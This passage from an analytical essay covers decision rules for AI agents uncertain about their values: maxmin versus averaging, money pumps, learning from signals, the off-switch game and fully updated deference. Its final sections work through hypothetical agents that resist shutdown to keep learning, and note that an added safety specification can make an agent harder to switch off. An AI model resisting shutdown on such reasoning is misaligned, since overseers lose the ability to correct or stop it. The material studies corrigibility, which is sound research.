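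If task values range from 0 to 5, a bonus of 6 for obedience makes obeying always worth more than disobeying. With three such tasks the bonus must exceed 15, and with no limit on the number of tasks no finite bonus is enough. With an infinite bonus, the agent could not compare tasks, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 3. A lexical utility avoids this because it compares options by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties.

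The argument therefore depends on task value having no upper limit. If a designer caps the total at 100, a bonus of 101 is enough to make the agent obey when it knows the outcomes of its actions. When outcomes are uncertain, the bonus needs to be larger. With a bonus of 10,000, the agent would accept at most a 1% chance of disobeying, even to gain the full 100. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms, including continuity.

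Lexical priority is stricter because the agent must not accept any additional chance of disobedience, but this can make it useless. If two plans differ even slightly in their chance of interfering with shutdown, the agent must choose the safer one, whatever happens to the task. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the rule "do not kill", which could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an agent can understand the instruction and still not know whether, say, a software update might make the shutdown mechanism fail. They also treat the instruction as given, so their model doesn't cover an agent that tries to influence whether anyone presses the button.

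## Learning about values and choosing over time

The rules compared so far rank options at a single moment, but most agents make a series of choices and learn between them. An averaging agent that plans ahead will still want to follow its plan later, whereas an agent that violates independence may want to abandon its plan, which can leave it worse off under every specification it considers.

### Trading away the result of a coin toss

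Suppose C is unavailable and a maxmin agent holds D, worth (2, 2). A trader offers to swap D for a fair toss between A and B. The toss is worth 2.5 under both specifications, so the agent accepts. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds A, which is worth (5, 0) and so has a maxmin score of 0. The trader then offers an option worth (1.9, 1.9) for A, and the agent accepts. If the coin lands tails, it makes the same trade for B. Either way it ends up with 1.9 under both specifications, although it could have kept 2.

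The trader can push the agent's outcome much lower. Under plain maxmin, the agent would exchange A for anything worth more than 0 under both specifications, so two trades can take it from 2 to 0.1. If its credences in v1 range from 0.2 to 0.8, A scores 1 and the agent refuses anything worth less. A narrower range reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. With credences from 0.4 to 0.6, a trader could still take the agent from a certain 2.4 to the toss, and then to a certain 2.1. An averaging agent with equal credences scores A at 2.5, so it refuses the second trade in each case.

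Decision theorists trace the problem to a conflict between two properties. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start. Consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the ethical theory, means that the agent's choice depends only on what can still happen. The maxmin agent plans to keep whatever the coin gives it. After heads, it disregards the possibility of holding B, which had balanced A, and so abandons the plan. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that any agent that violates the independence axiom must give up at least one of these properties.

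The agent is harder to exploit if it evaluates all its holdings together. Suppose it has won A on one toss and B on another, for a total value of (5, 5). Trading both away would leave it with (3.8, 3.8), and trading away only A would leave it with (1.9, 6.9), so it refuses both trades. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent facing many independent lotteries of limited variance should behave almost like an expected utility maximiser, even if it rejects independence. That argument applies to repeated coin tosses but not to uncertainty about the specifications, because the same specification is correct every time, so a hundred copies of A are worth (500, 0).

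### Foreseeing the trade or keeping to the plan

The agent that ends up with 1.9 is naive, because it picks the best plan at each stage without asking whether it will follow that plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them. It knows it would trade A or B for 1.9, so it compares 1.9 with the 2 units from D and keeps D. The trader gains nothing, but the agent gives up the toss, which both specifications rank above D.

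Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that money pumps can still work on sophisticated agents. On the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. Suppose the sophisticated agent can pay 0.3 units to cancel the trader's second offer. The toss is then worth 2.2 under both specifications, more than D is worth, so the agent pays. It ends up with (4.7, −0.3) or (−0.3, 4.7), when it could have had (5, 0) or (0, 5) by refusing the second offer.

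The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different response, resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent follows the plan it judged best at the start, so it tosses the coin and refuses to trade. It gets 2.5 under both specifications, and no trader can exploit it. But it gives up consequentialism, because its choices depend on its past. It would trade A for 1.9 if it had held A all along, but not if it got A from a toss.

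Thornley summarises Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute agents. If the agent still prefers 1.9 to A after heads, it acts against its own preferences. If its preferences have changed, nobody has defended the original ones. The post's reply is that a resolute agent's preferences were about whole plans from the beginning and never changed. A maxmin agent can give this answer only if it always takes the minimum over complete plans, and never over what remains of them.

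### Judging whole policies

Scott Garrabrant defends such an agent by rejecting the assumption that one should stop caring about a possibility after learning that it did not happen. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he wrote that every argument for utility functions that he knows of makes this assumption. An updateless agent chooses a policy for what to do after each observation and judges that policy by all its branches, even once it knows which branch it is on. Keeping A after heads and B after tails is worth 2.5 under both specifications, and trading is worth 1.9, so an updateless maxmin agent keeps A. Garrabrant's couple similarly move to Atlanta after the California job falls through.

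One commenter on the post objects that such an agent passes up something that would satisfy its preferences better in its actual circumstances. Falling for a money pump is bad for the same reason. In the example, if the coin lands heads and v2 is correct, the agent gets nothing and has turned down 1.9. The only point in its favor is that it would have held B if the coin had landed tails, and that should not count if the argument from mutual exclusion is right.

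Updateless choice protects an agent from exploitation if it violates independence, but does not by itself give it a reason to violate the axiom. Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that an agent choosing among complete plans has good reason to satisfy independence, and compared the axiom to a principle about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a plan look better than it does now, and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better. The same principle applies in reverse to results that would make a plan look worse, and the maxmin agent violates it by scoring the toss at 2.5 while knowing that it will score the result at 0 however the coin lands. An updateless agent avoids this drop by never rescoring. An averaging agent makes the same choices in these examples whether it chooses its policy in advance or waits.

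### A signal about values

An agent's later choices can differ from its plan even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In an example from Jessica Taylor's 2015 post, C is available again and the agent receives a signal before it chooses. Whichever specification is correct, the signal points to it with probability 0.75. An agent that follows the signal chooses A if it points to v1 and B if it points to v2. This policy yields 5 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 3.75 under both specifications. C is worth 3, so a maxmin agent plans to follow the signal. It can form this plan without credences, using only the signal's reliability under each specification. Taylor compares the method to frequentist statistics.

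Suppose the signal points to v1. Bayes' rule changes a credence of c in v1 to

0.75c / (0.75c + 0.25(1 − c)) = 3c / (1 + 2c).

If the signal points to v1, a credence of 0.5 in v1 rises to 0.75, but 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. If the agent's credences range from 0 to 1, updating each of them leaves that range unchanged, so the agent has learned nothing. A scores 0 and the agent chooses C. It also chooses C if the signal points to v2, so it always gets 3, which is worse under both specifications than the 3.75 it planned for. When the signal points to v1, an averaging agent that began with equal credences scores A at 3.75 and follows the signal.

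Evidence does narrow a range that excludes 0 and 1. After one signal for v1, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 becomes 0.43 to 0.92. A then scores 2.14, and the agent still chooses C. After a second signal for v1, the lowest credence is 0.69 and the agent chooses A. If the range had started at 0.01, the agent would have needed five such signals to choose A. Economists have modelled such learning since the early 2000s, usually so that ambiguity disappears as data accumulate. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* instead lets some ambiguity persist, because experimenters have found that people's violations of Savage's sure-thing principle do not fade.

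*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes an alternative rule, maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the credences that gave the observed signal the highest probability. If the agent starts with the full range of credences, one signal for v1 makes it certain of v1. The agent then follows the signal as planned, but it treats a signal that is wrong a quarter of the time as proof, and no later signal can change its mind.

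Taylor's low-impact AI has a similar difficulty, because it relies on observations that its designers supply. If those observations include the signal, following the signal just means choosing A, whose minimum is 0. As the designers tell the system more in advance, it can learn less about values from what they told it. Taylor saw no clear way to solve this and keep the system's worst-case guarantee.

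### When more evidence does harm

An averaging agent never expects to lose by receiving free evidence, because it can always ignore the evidence, but a maxmin agent that updates its credences can expect to lose. Suppose a maxmin agent with credences from 0.2 to 0.8 sees several independent signals like Taylor's before it chooses. The table shows the expected value of its eventual choice, which is the same under v1 and v2, alongside the expected value for an averaging agent that starts with equal credences.

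| Signals seen | Averaging | Maxmin with updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 4.22 | 3.80 |

The third signal affects the maxmin agent's choice only when the first two agree and it contradicts them. The lowest credence then falls back to 0.43 and the agent returns to C, although the evidence still favours one specification by two signals to one. A sophisticated maxmin agent would foresee this and give up to 0.14 units under both specifications to avoid seeing the third signal.

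In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) regard such behaviour as a reason to reject the whole approach. An earlier version of their article, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), contains an example that also works for value specifications. An agent is sure that v1 deserves a credence of one third but cannot divide the rest between v2 and v3. Its options F′ and G′ are worth (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) under v1, v2 and v3 respectively. Under maxmin, G′ scores 6.67 and F′ scores 3.33. If the agent learns that v3 is incorrect, its credence in v1 could be anything from one third to one. F′ still scores 3.33, but G′ now scores 0, so the agent switches to F′. If it is sophisticated enough to foresee this switch, it will refuse to find out whether v3 is correct.

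Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the available data. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after hearing it analyzed, and they think anyone would be embarrassed by this choice. They suggest that people distrust unknown odds because others can often manipulate the odds in ordinary life, and that people carry this habit into experiments where nobody can. If they are right, the habit does not support maxmin over values, since nobody can manipulate which specification is correct.

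Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent avoids finding out about v3 because doing so would leave the choice between F′ and G′ to its later preferences. It does not dislike the information itself, and would not mind finding out if it could commit to G′ beforehand. Information can never harm an agent that has complete and transitive preferences and can commit to any plan, because it could commit to ignoring what it learns. In Taylor's example, the signal is worth 0.75 to a maxmin agent that can commit to following it, and nothing to an agent with credences from 0 to 1 that cannot commit to this.

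The two sides disagree about whether it is reasonable to want such a commitment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think it is reasonable as a defence against an opponent or a craving for cigarettes, but they see a decision rule as a mental construct that the agent is free to change. Siniscalchi answers that some agents will keep these preferences after careful reflection, and that critics who call the preferences irrational are expressing their own tastes. That answer is less convincing in Taylor's example, where an agent that updates and then chooses C does worse under every specification it takes seriously.

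### Making later choices match the plan

A theory cannot fully combine dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, which are the three things Siniscalchi's title refers to. For each of the three, economists have proposed a repair that gives it up.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that an agent that uses maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of credences is rectangular and it updates each member by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set includes every combination of the credences the agent might hold after each possible observation. In Taylor's example with the full range, the agent might be certain of v2 after a signal for v1, and certain of v1 after a signal for v2. A rectangular set must therefore include the possibility that the signal is always wrong. If the signal is always wrong, following it scores 0, so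 the agent plans to choose C and does so.

This agent is consistent, but it must doubt a signal it knows to be right 75% of the time and allow for the possibility that the coin always selects whichever of A and B is worthless. The toss then scores 0 and the agent keeps D, so the trader cannot exploit it. But under both specifications, D is worth less than the toss and C is worth less than following the signal, so the agent violates the Pareto condition in both cases. Applying caution to each outcome separately had the same effect.

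Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that restricting credences merely avoids the difficult cases. The agent choosing between F′ and G′ has a rectangular set of credences if it is about to learn whether v1 is correct, but not if it is about to learn whether v3 is. To make the set rectangular in the second case, the agent would have to allow credences in v1 from 1/9 to 1, even though it is sure the right figure is 1/3. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a similar condition for the smooth rule.

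Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. After an observation, their agent discards whichever credences would make it abandon its plan, then updates the rest. In Taylor's example, the agent drops every initial credence in v1 below 1/3 after a signal for v1. The remaining credences rise to at least 0.6, A scores 3, and the agent has no reason to prefer C. Hanany and Klibanoff show that a dynamically consistent maxmin agent cannot in general update independently of the problem it faces. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the method to variational preferences, the smooth rule and minimax regret.

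The drawback is that the agent's credences respond to things that are not evidence. If C were worth 3.5 instead of 3, the agent would have to discard every initial credence in v1 below 0.44, although C's value is not evidence about whether v1 is correct. When the agent tosses the coin and has to resist the offer of 1.9, it discards credences in v1 below 0.38 after heads and above 0.62 after tails, so the result of a fair coin toss changes its view of what is valuable.

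Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that such an agent lets sunk costs affect its choices. Suppose it must choose between 10 units under v1 and 10 units under v2, and can first pay to receive another 10 under v3 whichever it chooses. After deciding whether to pay, it learns whether v3 is correct, and then it chooses. If the price is 3, it pays, and if it then learns that v3 is incorrect, it chooses the 10 units under v2. If the price is 4, it does not pay, and after the same news it chooses the 10 units under v1. Siniscalchi thinks a defender of the rule can accept this, since the rule is meant to make choices depend on context, but has a related worry. Ambiguity is supposed to reflect a lack of information, yet under this rule the same news can leave an agent with a range of credences in one problem and a single credence in another.

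*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) gives up dynamic consistency and develops sophisticated choice into a theory called consistent planning. The economist Robert Strotz proposed the idea in the 1950s, when he wrote that a person should choose "the best plan among those" they will actually follow. Later writers often treated it as a game between a person's present and future selves. Siniscalchi derives it from one agent's initial preferences over decision trees, which show the choices and observations still to come. In Taylor's example, an agent with the full range of credences prefers being bound to follow the signal over C, but is indifferent between C and seeing the signal before choosing freely. These preferences show that the agent expects to choose C, without positing a second self.

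The table shows the expected value each approach achieves under both specifications, for an agent with credences from 0 to 1.

| Approach | Coin toss with the later offer | Taylor's signal | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive maxmin | 1.9 | 3 | Dynamic consistency |
| Consistent planning | 2 | 3 | Dynamic consistency |
| Rectangular credences | 2 | 3 | Free choice of credences |
| Resolute choice or plan-dependent updating | 2.5 | 3.75 | Consequentialism |

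An averaging agent with equal credences also gets 3.75 from the signal, and it gives up none of the three.

### Deferring to people

An agent that expects to learn about values from people has a reason to let them overrule it. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose the action to a person who can approve it or switch the robot off. Stuart Russell gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking immediately has an expected value of 10, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant asks first, she accepts the booking whenever its value is positive, which happens 60% of the time. Accepted bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value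 of 18.

Asking is at least as good as the alternatives if it carries no penalty and the person knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, because she approves only actions worth taking. If she makes mistakes, this holds only if the assistant is also uncertain enough about her utility for her answer to be useful. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for their version of the game.

Maxmin can make an agent less willing to ask a person before acting. Suppose the agent can propose A to someone who knows which specification is correct. The person approves A if v1 is correct and otherwise switches the agent off, which leads to D, so asking has the profile (5, 2). An averaging agent with equal credences scores asking at 3.5, above C's 3, so it asks. A plain maxmin agent scores asking at 2, so it chooses C. If maxmin is instead applied over credences in v1 from 0.2 to 0.8, asking scores 2.6, which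 is still below 3. If the person could also order B, asking would be worth 5 under both specifications, and both the averaging and maxmin agents would ask.

### When the agent has finished learning

An AI that defers to people because it can learn from them may stop deferring when it has nothing left to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that gives equal credence to three utility functions and believes people know which is correct. The AI begins to pursue the first function and sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that the programmers will serve the correct one better than it could by compromising between the other two, so it lets them switch it off. But it may do better by avoiding shutdown, observing people to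 find out which function is correct, and then pursuing that one. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

For example, suppose that if people switch the agent off, they will achieve a value of 4 under whichever specification is correct. An agent that resists can see several of Taylor's signals and then choose among A, B and C. For an averaging agent with equal credences, resisting is worth 3.94 with two signals and 4.22 with three. It therefore accepts shutdown if it expects at most two signals and resists if it expects three.

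Making the evidence unavailable does not solve the problem. As Arbital points out, the AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on which function is correct, and it can learn from any behaviour that depends on this. If no observation can resolve the remaining uncertainty, the AI averages over it and acts as if it had one fixed utility function.

Whether maxmin changes this depends on how the agent treats evidence. A maxmin agent that judges whole policies resists shutdown exactly when the averaging agent does, because resisting and then following the majority of three signals is worth 4.22 under both specifications. Taylor's convention of setting shutdown's value at zero makes no difference, because resisting then scores 0.22 under both.

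A sophisticated maxmin agent that updates a full range of credences cannot learn. It knows that it would choose C whatever it observed, so resisting is worth 3 and it accepts shutdown however much evidence it could collect. With credences from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent can learn, but more slowly. Three signals are worth only 3.80 to it and four are worth 4.32, so it resists once it can expect four. A naive agent with the full range does worst, because it resists shutdown in order to learn, then disregards what it has learned and chooses C.

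Even the agent that cannot learn defers only while the worst case of shutdown is better than the worst case of its best compromise. If C were worth 4.5 under both specifications, the agent would resist shutdown. It would also resist if its designers added a third specification under which C is worth 0 and leaving people in charge is worth −10. Adding a specification as a safety measure can therefore make the agent harder to switch off.

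If the correct specification is on the agent's list and its signals are as reliable as it thinks, resisting after enough learning produces more value by that specification. But the list may omit the correct one. In that case, the programmers want to stop the agent because they think its conclusions will be wrong even after it has seen all the evidence. Arbital suggests that a solution would need an AI that can believe this about itself, and compares its position to Death in Damascus, a dilemma in which a person learns from an excellent predictor that they will die in whichever city they choose. Neither averaging nor maxmin gives an agent that belief, because both rules only combine the specifications on its list.
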